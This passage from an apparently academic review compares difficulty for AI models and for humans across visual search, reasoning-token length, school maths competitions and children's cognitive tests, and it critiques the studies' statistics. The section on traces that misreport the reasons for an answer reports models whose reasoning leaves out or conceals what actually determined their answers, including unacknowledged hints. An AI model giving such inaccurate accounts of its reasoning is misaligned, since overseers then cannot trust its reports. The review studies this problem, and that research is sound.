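- In T-versus-L search, all the letters are black. Both letters consist of the same two strokes, so only the arrangement of the strokes distinguishes them, and people again search serially.
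- Search asymmetry means that swapping target and distractors changes the difficulty. People quickly find a tilted bar among vertical ones but are slower to find a vertical bar among tilted ones.

The displays contained 4, 8, 16 or 32 items, and the target was present in half of them. Wick gave the feature and conjunction displays to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with and without extended reasoning), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models in the study, did the other tasks. Wick compared the feature and conjunction results with 75,910 human trials that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2010. Wick had no matching human data for the other tasks and relied on typical findings from the literature.

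### Where effort rises as it does in people

Every model solved all the feature displays, and none used more than half a token extra for each additional item. On conjunction displays containing the target, GPT-5.5 used 4.98 extra tokens per item, so a display of 32 letters took about 140 more tokens than one of four. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning on, used 2.76 extra tokens per item.

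Wick then averaged the results for each combination of search type, display size and target presence, which gave 16 pairs of human times and token counts. Human times and token counts correlated at 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlations for o4-mini (0.37) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.21) were not statistically significant. o4-mini was right only 54% of the time on conjunction displays with 32 letters, close to guessing, and its token count did not rise reliably with the number of letters. It seems to have stopped searching when the displays became crowded.

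A model might write more about a crowded picture just because there is more to describe. Wick acknowledges this possibility, but the feature displays count against it, since they were just as crowded and took no extra tokens. Crowded displays could also take more tokens because small letters are hard to make out. To test this, Wick blurred the strokes while keeping the colours and layout. Mild blur did not increase GPT-5.5's token use, but extreme blur did. Most of the tokens it normally used therefore don't seem to come from reading small shapes. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote too little for the same test to be useful.

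### Where the models differ from people

Suppose a person checks n letters one at a time, spends t milliseconds on each and never rechecks any. If the target is present, the person finds it after checking (n + 1)/2 letters on average, so each added letter adds t/2 to the response time. If the target is absent, the person has to check all n letters, so each added letter adds t. Response time should therefore rise twice as steeply with the number of letters when the target is absent as when it is present. In the human data, it rose 2.8 times as steeply.

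| Search and searcher | Slope, target present | Slope, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, people | 9.2 ms per item | 25.7 ms per item |
| Conjunction, GPT-5.5 | 4.98 tokens per item | 2.94 tokens per item |
| Conjunction, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 tokens per item | 0.07 tokens per item |
| T versus L, GPT-5.5 | 3.8 tokens per item | 12.5 tokens per item |

In conjunction search, both models reversed the human order. Wick suggests that they may use tokens to confirm and locate a target they have found but stop early when they are about to answer "no". The models could still be searching serially, but with a different stopping rule from humans.

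The reversal is narrower than Wick's summary implies, however. In T-versus-L search, GPT-5.5's slope was more than three times as steep when the target was absent as when it was present, and human slopes are also steeper when the target is absent. In the asymmetry task, the displays that took the model the most reasoning also had no target. The claim that models use more reasoning to confirm that a target is present than that it is absent therefore fits only the conjunction displays.

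In the counting task, the models had to report how many black Ts were hidden among black Ls. GPT-5.5 was exactly right 99.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 96.7%. Neither showed a reliable tendency to undercount, even in crowded displays. For the most crowded displays, GPT-5.5 used more than 1,000 tokens per image, about ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.8.

The contrast with people is less well supported. People who have found one target often miss the next, for instance when they check X-rays or luggage, and Wick expected the same in this task but did not test any people. The summary also lists counting beyond four as a point of difference, although no display had more than four targets. The result shows that newer models can count separate letters accurately, but not whether they can handle the overlapping shapes that the models failed on in Budny's experiments.

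Claude Opus 4.8 is the hardest case for the measure. Wick ran it in a mode that lets the model decide how much to reason. In T-versus-L search, it used three or four tokens however many letters there were, and it was always right. On a graph of effort, this looks exactly like pop-out, although people are slow at the same search. Wick interprets the flat line as a sign that the model did not deliberate, and warns against concluding that the search took little computation. The model still had to find the T, but it did so while processing the image and the question, and a count of reasoning tokens leaves that computation out.

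The asymmetry task shows the risk of looking at effort alone. Both models had the most difficulty when every bar was vertical and they were asked whether any was tilted. GPT-5.5 was always right, but it used a median of 241 tokens on these displays and 69 on the reverse ones. Claude Opus 4.8 produced little reasoning and was right on 51 of 100, about what guessing would give, compared with 96 of 100 on the reverse displays. The same difficulty appeared as extra tokens in one model and as errors in the other. People find it easy to rule out a tilted bar among vertical ones, so the models' asymmetry differed from that of people. The two questions also differed in one word, "tilted" or "vertical", and Wick did not check whether the wording contributed.

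### Cost, habit or style

A long trace may mean that a problem needed a lot of computation, or only that the model learned in training to write at length about problems of that type. In 2026, PNAS, which had published de Varda's study, ran several critical letters on this issue, along with replies. Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, using a comparison of birds and cars to illustrate the point. Vankov and colleagues raised the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no change in accuracy on five of six tasks. They also found long reasoning traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2, and concluded that length may reflect learned wordiness. The most direct objection to the measure came from Y. Hu, who argued in the letter *"Thinking traces" in large reasoning models*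 that the traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps shape what the model writes next without faithfully recording the computation behind the answer.

De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to account for the effort of human thinking. This fairly answers part of the objection, since response time is useful to psychologists even though it doesn't describe what the person thought. They also limited their claim to a regularity in how much work different problems demand, and did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm. The reply does not settle whether the extra tokens are needed, which matters if trace length is supposed to measure effort.

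Some results suggest that reasoning length does depend on how demanding a problem is. Hu and Wang compared arithmetic problems that require carrying a digit, such as 27 + 15, with problems that don't, such as 21 + 15. Carrying reliably slows people when the problem is written in digits but not when it is written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for carrying problems in digits, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not reproduce the pattern. A general tendency to be wordy would not obviously explain the larger model's result.

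Other results suggest that training influences trace length. Hu and Wang report an earlier experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement. The smaller models' output still looked like extended reasoning, but the average correlation between their trace lengths and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained models on the steps of a maze-solving algorithm, so the exact number of operations each maze required was known. On unfamiliar mazes, trace length matched that number only loosely, and the mazes where it did match resembled those in training. These models were trained from scratch on a single task, and large reasoning models may behave differently. But if trace length partly measures familiarity, it could still correlate with human response time, because people are also slower on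 unfamiliar problems.

Reasoning length also does not always increase with difficulty. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more reasoning tokens when it only had to square a number than when it had to add and then square, even though it was less accurate on the compound task.

Hu and Wang tried to vary the amount of reasoning by running two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. The models matched people almost equally well at each setting. Hu and Wang infer that training fixed how the models distribute their effort. But the setting barely changed trace length, and had practically no effect on it in arithmetic, so the experiment is weak evidence of what more or less reasoning would do. The small effect on accuracy that Vankov and colleagues found is hard to interpret for the same reason.

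Wang proposes a stronger test, which builds on a suggestion in Hu's letter. Researchers would assign each run a token budget at random, repeat the runs many times and estimate

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

This is the probability of a correct answer when the researcher, not the model, sets the budget B to b tokens. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the extra tokens help the model reach correct answers. If accuracy levels off while the traces continue to grow, much of their length is unnecessary.

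Models sometimes keep writing after they have in effect settled on an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* uses probes, tools that read a model's internal state, to detect when this happens. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. How often models wrote past it varied with the difficulty of the task, so the extra tokens may distort comparisons between easy and hard items. Counting tokens only up to that point would give a closer counterpart to response time, which ends when the person responds.

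### Traces that misreport the reasons for an answer

The content of a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Shah and colleagues note that a model may justify an answer its internal state already contained, or leave out the information that determined the answer. They add that some of the text may reflect the requested format and have little to do with the problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that traces influence models' answers, but that the models do not acknowledge this influence.

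A common test of faithfulness puts a hint in the question and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its reasoning trace. Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be incomplete without being false, because it compresses a large computation into a short text. Many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to write more.

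People also report their own thinking unreliably. Jessica (2026), in *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense*, describes the common argument that it is therefore unfair to demand complete faithfulness from a model's traces when nobody demands it from people. This argument helps defend de Varda's use of trace length, which doesn't depend on the content of the traces. It gives less support to reading the steps of a visual search from the text. Wick notes that only the traces from individual trials could show whether GPT-5.5 stops early on "no" answers or does not search item by item at all. A trace that lists every letter in turn would be some evidence of serial search, but the model could have found the target before it wrote the list.

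## School mathematics competitions

The comparisons described so far involved at most a few thousand people each. The Mathematical Kangaroo, a contest that started in France in 1991, has records for far more people, because over six million pupils in more than 90 countries take part every year. Each test has 24 or 30 multiple-choice problems with five options, and many depend on a picture. The problems are puzzles that need little taught mathematics, unlike the arithmetic and fraction items of a classroom test. The setters give each problem three, four or five points according to how hard they expect it to be for the pupils' age group.

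### SMART-840

Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, collected all 840 problems from the American tests of 2020 to 2024, which cover grades 1 to 12 (ages of about 6 to 18). Nearly 30,000 pupils a year took these tests and averaged 64%. GPT-4o scored 42%. Claude 3 Sonnet was the best of the models, with a published average of 49.7%. However, its scores for the six pairs of grades average about 46%, so the published figure is probably its grade 11–12 score copied into the wrong column.

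The models seemed to do worst on problems for younger children. GPT-4o scored 42.5% on the tests for grades 1 and 2 and 50% on those for grades 11 and 12, and Gemini Pro rose from 26% to 41%. Cherian and colleagues suggest that the models lack the core skills that the early problems test. Their own breakdown by type of problem offers a simpler explanation:

| | Grades 1–2 | Grades 11–12 |
|---|---|---|
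| Share of problems with a picture | 89% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, problems with a picture | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o, text-only problems | 92.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o, all problems | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Pupils, problems with a picture | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Pupils, text-only problems | 64.5% | 65.9% |

GPT-4o did worse on the older pupils' problems, both with and without pictures. Its overall score rose only because half of those problems have no picture, while nearly all of the youngest children's problems have one, an example of Simpson's paradox. GPT-4o was poor at problems with pictures, but this is little evidence that it found easy mathematics harder than difficult mathematics. The 92.3% is also based on only 13 problems.

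### Measures of shared difficulty

Cherian and colleagues then asked, grade by grade, whether the models solved the same problems as the pupils. Their main measure is the difficulty index, which despite its name is high for easy problems:

difficulty index = correct answers / all attempts

The discriminative index is high for problems that strong pupils solve and weak pupils miss:

discriminative index = difficulty index among the top fifth of pupils − difficulty index among the bottom fifth

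If 90% of the top fifth of pupils and 30% of the bottom fifth solve a problem, its discriminative index is 0.6. A third measure, the weight correlation, uses the setters' judgement instead of the pupils' results, converting problem values of three, four and five points to 1, 0.66 and 0.33. For each measure, Cherian and colleagues calculated Pearson's r between its values and a model's answers, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

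Correlations with the difficulty index ranged from −0.09 to 0.27 across three models and twelve grades. The paper reports this as no significant correlation, which is a little too strong. With 150 problems, a correlation of about 0.16 is statistically significant, and all twelve values for grades 9 to 12 lie between 0.16 and 0.26. The correlation in those grades is real but very weak, since even 0.26 explains about 7% of the variation.

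They also report "surprising negative correlations", and at least one of these seems to be a misreading. It involves the entropy of the pupils' choices, which measures how widely they spread over the five options:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pupils who chose option k. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and about 2.3 if choices are spread evenly, so a high value marks a confusing problem. The correlations between H and the models' answers were mostly negative, down to −0.26, and Cherian and colleagues conclude that the problems that confuse children do not confuse models. But if a correct answer counts as 1, a negative correlation means that models, like pupils, were wrong more often on the confusing problems. The same objection applies to the negative correlations for the time pupils took, unless the researchers coded slower problems with lower numbers.

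### M3Kang

*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of 1,747 problems from the Catalan tests of 2007 to 2024, translated into many languages. Guessing would score 20%. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 67.1%, the open model Kimi-Thinking 50.5% and GPT-4o 43.7%, while some small models scored near or below chance. MoonDream scored lowest, at 8.9%, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

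For the 2024 tests, the Catalan mathematical society supplied the results of over 68,000 pupils aged 10 to 18 on each of 114 problems. Pupils could leave problems blank and lost points for wrong answers, whereas the models had to answer every problem. To make the scores comparable, Torres-Camps and colleagues credited pupils with a fifth of a point per blank, the expected result of guessing. The tests have eight levels, numbered from 0 for the youngest pupils to 7 for the oldest. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 87% of pupils at level 0 and more than 99% at levels 3 to 7. Kimi-Thinking beat 47% at level 0 and about 95% at levels 3 to 6.

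Torres-Camps and colleagues repeated the three measures with Spearman's rank correlation. The table gives the range of correlations in each study.

| Measure | SMART-840 (3 models, 12 grades) | M3Kang (7 models, 8 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty index | −0.09 to 0.27 | −0.57 to 0.92 |
| Discriminative index | −0.25 to 0.17 | −0.53 to 0.68 |
| Weight correlation | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.72 to 0.44 |

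The weight correlations cannot be compared directly, because SMART-840 gives the highest weight to the easiest problems and M3Kang gives it to the hardest. A model that does worse on the problems the setters consider harder would have a positive correlation in SMART-840 and a negative one in M3Kang.

The M3Kang correlations vary so widely mainly because each level has only about 14 problems. With 14 problems, a correlation must reach about 0.54 in either direction to be statistically significant. Only four of the 56 correlations for the difficulty index do, and chance alone would produce about three. One of the four, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4 at level 1, is too high to attribute to chance, but no other model comes close at that level. The seven models' average correlations over the eight levels range from −0.12 to 0.08.

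Torres-Camps and colleagues infer that models and pupils may solve problems in fundamentally different ways. The averages near zero suggest a poor match, but 14 problems per level are too few to rule out a moderate one.

### Picture problems for older and younger pupils

M3Kang also found that most models did better on picture problems for older pupils than on those for younger ones, and the trend was strongest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simpson's paradox can't explain this, since the comparison includes only problems with pictures. On text-only problems, accuracy tended to fall as the level rose.

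After looking through the problems, Torres-Camps and colleagues suggest that the role of the picture changes with the pupils' age. In problems for younger pupils, the difficulty is visual, such as seeing which shape fits a gap. In problems for older pupils, the difficulty is in the reasoning, and the text often describes the figure. Modern models have been trained on many olympiad-style geometry problems and can often do that reasoning from the text alone. Some problems for older pupils still depend on the picture. In one level 6 problem, pupils see a closed path drawn on a box and must pick which of several unfolded boxes could not be the same one.

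The explanation is plausible but is based on inspection. A direct test would withhold the pictures and check whether accuracy on the older pupils' problems stays nearly the same. The three leading models in SMART-840 showed no such rise on picture problems, which fits the idea that stronger reasoning produces the rise.

In the 2024 tests, pupils found picture problems easier than text-only ones, while every model that scored above chance did better on the text-only ones. In *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which uses Kangaroo problems in four languages, the difference in performance between problems with and without images was smaller for weaker models.

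### A jigsaw problem

In a grade 3 problem from SMART-840, four jigsaw pieces form a rectangle with a calculation on it, and the pupil has to work out the result. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro both answered incorrectly. GPT-4o listed the pieces as 3, 2, 1 and a plus sign, then looked for a true equation among combinations such as 3 + 2 = 1. Gemini Pro described fitting the pieces together and reported the sum 18 + 6.

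An invented problem of the same kind makes the possible errors easier to trace. The pieces lie on the page in the order 3, 1, +, 2, and the options are 6, 15, 24, 33 and 42. The edges have these shapes:

| Piece | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | round hole | square tab |
| 1 | flat | round tab |
| + | square hole | pointed tab |
| 2 | pointed hole | flat |

The piece with the flat left edge comes first, and its round tab fits the round hole of the 3. Matching the remaining pieces the same way gives 13 + 2 = 15.

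A child might ignore how the jigsaw pieces fit together and add the three numbers to get 6. Another might read the pieces in the order they appear on the page, as 31 + 2, and answer 33. Both children can see the tabs but have not used them.

A VLM might fail because its encoder did not preserve the difference between a round tab and a pointed one. Its language model might then guess an arrangement that makes a sensible sum. Every arrangement with a two-digit number and a one-digit number gives 15, 24 or 33, so the model would be right one time in three, sometimes with 12 + 3, which the edges rule out. If it answered 33, it would make the same mistake as the second child for a different reason.

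The table of edges contains everything needed to solve the problem, so a language model given it as text would have a short chain of matches to follow. Problems for older pupils are closer to this case because they label lengths and angles, which the text often repeats.

### Estimating how hard an exam question is

All of these comparisons require the model to solve the problem. Another way to look for a shared sense of difficulty is to ask the model how hard a problem would be for pupils. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) had ten models each rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam.

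The official difficulty comes from item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. ENEM uses this formula for the probability that a student of ability θ answers a question correctly:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students, and c is the chance of a correct guess. If c is 0.2, a student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 0.6 probability of answering correctly (0.2 + 0.8/2). Brant and colleagues converted b to the same scale from 1 to 10.

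With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the official difficulty ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models underestimated difficulty, o3 by about three points. Assigning every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error than any of the models did, but it would not have distinguished harder questions from easier ones.

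Of the 264 mathematics questions, 165 include a diagram, graph, table or photograph. Students found these about 0.39 standard deviations easier than the others. The models' ratings hardly differed between the two groups of questions (0.01). The Catalan pupils also did better on problems with pictures.

However, Brant and colleagues gave the models written descriptions instead of the pictures. GPT-4o wrote most of these descriptions, and the researchers deliberately left small transcription errors in them. A graph can spare a student a paragraph of reading, but describing it adds a paragraph to the model's input, which may be why the advantage disappeared. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that process images directly.

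Training on students' answers gives much better estimates. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the answer choices of students of different abilities, on questions with and without images. Question difficulties calculated from its simulated answers correlated at 0.85 with the true difficulties. This is useful for exam boards, but it doesn't show that the same questions are hard for a general-purpose VLM, because the model learned the pattern from students' answers.

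### Questions with the picture or the text removed

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, adapted item response theory to VLMs. They tested 24 models on questions from three benchmarks, giving them both the picture and the text, only the picture, only the text, and neither. They used the answers to estimate how much each question depends on having the picture and the text together.

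To find out whether people depend on the combination in the same questions, they asked nine crowd workers to answer each of 200 questions per benchmark, in full or with one half missing. For people, the gain from having both is

gain = accuracy with both − the higher of the accuracies with picture only and text only

The rank correlation between people's gain and the models' estimate was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding. It was 0.09 on MMMU, which has university-level questions, and −0.15 on MathVista, a mathematical benchmark. Uebayashi and colleagues conclude that people and VLMs combine pictures and text differently.

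The MathVista data can't support much of a conclusion, because many of the workers were probably guessing. They were right only 23% of the time, against 52% for the models, and agreed little with one another. They also scored 23 points lower on average with the whole question than with the better of its two halves, and extra information is unlikely to hurt people who are trying to solve a problem. The Kangaroo pupils, who had entered a contest, are a better source of human data.

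### What high scores do to the comparison

Accuracy on competition mathematics has risen quickly since these studies. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, April 2026) contains 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 69.3% on it. In July, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 100% on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), so they made no errors to compare with the contestants'. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 100%, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

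In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) show what happens as models approach that point. They gave VLMs images of 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which they had error rates from hundreds of thousands of candidates. Human and model performance matched more closely than in the Kangaroo studies. The candidates' error rate explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately and 18% when they reasoned first, equivalent to correlations with magnitudes of about 0.52 and 0.42. Part of the improvement probably comes from having more problems and from averaging over many models, which gives each problem a graded score instead of a single right or wrong.

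With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, which means that it missed two of the 339 problems. If a model misses a share p of the problems, and the missed ones are on average z standard deviations harder for people than the whole set, the correlation between its errors and human difficulty is

r = z √(p / (1 − p))

A model that missed exactly the harder half of a test would have a z and an r of about 0.8. For Gemini 3 Pro, the square root that multiplies z is 0.077, so r would be only about 0.15 even if its two missed problems were two standard deviations harder than average for people. A low correlation for such a model gives almost no information about how closely its difficulties match people's.

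Park and colleagues propose an index for comparing strong models. For the hard and the easy problems separately, they take S, the share of problems on which the model's error rate is above the candidates', and measure how far reasoning reduces it:

index = (fall in S on hard problems) − (fall in S on easy problems)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an index of +24.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 an index of −4.0, although their accuracy is similar. Park and colleagues give a model that fails where people fail as an example of a positive index, but the formula implies the opposite. Suppose a model gets everything wrong without reasoning, and reasoning fixes only the easy problems. S then falls from 1 to 0 on the easy problems and stays at 1 on the hard ones, so the index is −1, even though the model now fails exactly where people do. The index still shows that two models with similar scores can differ in where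 reasoning helps them.

The length of the models' reasoning still varies when they get nearly every answer right. In the Korean data, models wrote about 100 more tokens for each percentage-point increase in the candidates' error rate. The correlation between tokens and error rate was 0.59, close to the average of 0.57 that de Varda's group found between tokens and human response time. The same doubts about trace length apply here.

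## Models compared with children aged 5 to 12

Each age group in the Kangaroo contest takes its own test, so the results are a poor guide to how any one ability grows between the ages of six and eleven. Claims about learning need evidence of that growth, because adults' answers show only the result of learning, and two different learning processes could produce the same result after acquiring skills in a different order and making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues hope that comparing VLMs with children will help establish which parts of cognitive development need something innate and which can arise from statistical learning and rich experience.

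Many earlier comparisons with children measured only overall accuracy or covered a single ability, such as word learning or visual analogies. *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, for example, reports that the best tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 52% on tasks such as counting and visual tracking, while five-year-olds scored 96%. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored below six-year-olds on BabyVision. Such results give a rough estimate of a model's mental age. Tan and colleagues built LEVANTE-bench to also compare the mistakes that models and children make.

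### Six tasks and 1,547 children

The data come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), an international project that the Jacobs Foundation started. Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)*, argue that research on child development still relies too much on group averages, brief observations and single settings, although children of the same age differ widely. The project therefore offers researchers in many countries one free set of tests. *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* describes nine of them, which together take about an hour, and reports their reliability in 1,034 children.

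Tan and colleagues chose the six that suit a VLM and have a simple multiple-choice format:

| Task | What the child does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | match a word to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Sentence understanding | match a sentence to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Mathematics | identify and compare numbers, calculate, work with fractions | 25% |
| Matrix reasoning | choose the image that completes a 3×3 pattern | 25% |
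| Theory of mind | say what the people in a story believe or feel | 25% to 50% |
| Mental rotation | pick the turned copy of a shape over its turned mirror image | 50% |

The 1,547 children gave 309,108 answers, about 200 each. Of these children, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. LEVANTE warns against comparing the countries' scores because the sites recruited and tested children in different ways.

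The study compared the children with 22 models. Nineteen were open models from five families, ranging from 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three were commercial: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in a new order each time.

### The Rasch model

LEVANTE's tests are adaptive, meaning the computer picks each question based on how the child has done so far. This spares younger children questions that are too hard, such as fractions, and keeps older children from getting bored, but it makes raw scores useless for comparison. A six-year-old and an eleven-year-old might each get 12 out of 20 questions right, the younger on easy questions and the older on hard ones.

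The Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory, places both children on one scale. It gives each child an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The probability of a correct answer then depends only on the difference between them, as in the formula in Columbia Public Health's *Rasch Modeling*:

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a probability of 0.5. For a child one unit above the difficulty, the formula gives 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.73, and for a child one unit below it gives 0.27. This is the ENEM formula with a set to 1 and c set to 0. In practice LEVANTE keeps the guessing term, c, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. The 0.73 then becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 0.80. (For mental rotation, LEVANTE also lets a vary between questions.)

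Tan and colleagues used the estimated difficulty δ to measure how hard each question is for children in general, regardless of which children received it. They used ability and difficulty together to predict how every child would have done on every question, which gave them the children's average accuracy on each task. The human score therefore includes predictions for questions that some children were never asked, such as fractions questions for six-year-olds.

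### Matching the difficulty of whole tasks

Larger models were generally more accurate. Most models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, but poorly on matrix reasoning. All of them scored close to chance on mental rotation.

Tan and colleagues correlated each model's accuracy on the six tasks with the children's. The correlations were positive, so tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for models. Larger and more accurate models had higher correlations, but even the commercial models' correlations were significantly below the children's split-half correlation, estimated from 1,000 random splits. The gap seems to come from two tasks, since the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mental rotation.

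With only six tasks, a single model's correlation with the children's scores has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the upward trend across many models is better evidence than any one model's value. The number of answer options also affects the correlation. A model that guessed every answer would score 50% on mental rotation and 25% on most of the other tasks because of the test format. This may partly explain why the smallest models matched the children worst.

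### Matching the difficulty of single items

Within each task, Tan and colleagues correlated how easy each item was for children with the share of runs in which the model solved it. Most of the correlations were positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. They report no split-half reliability for individual items, so it is hard to judge how much noise in the children's data lowered the correlations.

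Children and models found different kinds of question easy, which explains some of the mismatch. Relative to each group's average on the mathematics test, children did better than the models on addition and on finding a missing number, and worse on multiplication and fractions. The models did worst on mathematics questions that asked them to count objects in a picture, which is one of the first things children learn. A plausible reason is that fractions appear with worked solutions in a lot of text, while counting depends on the image.

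In theory of mind, how well children did depended on whether a question concerned the facts of the story, someone's emotions or someone's false belief, while models did about equally well on all three. Flat shapes were easier to rotate than three-dimensional ones for children but harder for models, although this may mean little because every model was close to guessing. Sentence understanding was the only area where similar kinds of item were easy or hard for both children and models.

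The researchers could not calculate a mathematics correlation for GPT 5.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both models got every item in the analysis right. This ceiling effect is harder to avoid with children than with adults. A researcher comparing models with mathematics students can switch to harder problems, but a nine-year-old would only guess at problems hard enough for GPT 5.3 to get some wrong, and guesses have no pattern for a model to match.

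Mental rotation has the opposite problem, a floor effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, its share of correct answers over ten runs will still vary by luck, falling between about 34% and 66% on two-thirds of the items. Correlations between these shares and how hard children find the items will mostly be noise around zero. The most useful items for comparing models with children are those that both sometimes get wrong, and for the strongest models LEVANTE-bench has few of these outside matrix reasoning.

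### Matching the choice of wrong answers

The third comparison looks at all the answers that children and models chose, including the wrong ones. Tan and colleagues measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how badly one set of shares would predict another. If dₖ is the share of children who chose option k, and mₖ is the share of the model's runs that did, then

D = Σ dₖ ln(dₖ / mₖ)

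The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. In an invented item with four options, A is correct and half of the children choose it:

| Who answers | A (correct) | B | C | D | Divergence from the children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Model that shares the children's favourite mistake | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Model with a different favourite mistake | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.22 |
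| Model that guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.6 |

For the model whose most common mistake matches the children's, the sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2), or −0.09 + 0.12 = 0.03. Options C and D add nothing because the model's shares equal the children's. The sum for the last row would be infinite because it involves dividing by zero, so Tan and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every share.

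Children of different abilities see different questions, so the researchers sorted the children into ability bands one unit of θ wide and compared each model with each band separately. They left out any item that fewer than ten children in a band had answered.

In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models came closest to the more able children, and the smallest models came closest to the less able ones, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the divergence between models and children depended more on the particular model and was mostly similar across ability bands. In mental rotation, this divergence was low and nearly constant for every model.

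Accuracy alone could produce much of the size effect, so the effect doesn't show that small models make the mistakes of young children. In the invented item, the model that is always right has by far the worst match with a group in which half are right. If a more able group chooses A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, that model's divergence falls to 0.22, while the guessing model's rises from 0.22 to 1.33. The ranking of the two models reverses, although neither chooses wrong answers as children do.

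A fairer test would compare only the wrong answers, with their shares rescaled to add up to 100%. In the invented item, the children's mistakes split 60/20/20 between B, C and D. The model that shares their most common mistake then has a divergence of 0.02, the guessing model 0.15 and the model with a different most common mistake 0.44, so the measure now separates the last two. It would be undefined for a model that made no mistakes, which is the ceiling effect again.

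Low divergences in mental rotation are also easy to misread. With only two options, a model that guesses has a divergence of about 0.08 from a group of children who are right 70% of the time, and its divergence can't exceed 0.69 however the children answer. The models look close to the children on this task mainly because two options leave so little room to differ.

Ten runs per item also make the measure noisy. A model that chooses option D 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never choosing it in ten runs. If 10% of children choose D, missing it by chance adds about 2.5 to the model's divergence, over ten times the divergence between the children and the guessing model in the table. Adding 0.01 to each share instead of 10⁻¹² would lower the always-correct model's divergence from 12.6 to a little over 1, so the choice of constant affects how the models compare. Tan and colleagues acknowledge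 that more precise estimates would need many more runs.

### Why mental rotation resisted every prompt

The failure at mental rotation agrees with the steep decline that Budny's group found with rotated letters. In a preliminary study, Tan and colleagues tried to improve mental rotation in small and medium-sized open models with hints about mirror images, step-by-step instructions and majority votes over several answers, but none of these reliably raised performance above chance.

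Some scores looked better than chance at first. Three models that other teams had trained for spatial reasoning all scored exactly 59.0%. A model can get this score on a two-option test without looking at the shapes if it always picks the same position and the correct answer is there 59% of the time. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the options. The best score in the study, 62.7%, was not significantly different from what always picking one position would produce. The percentages fit a test of 83 items, which would put the two scores only three items apart.

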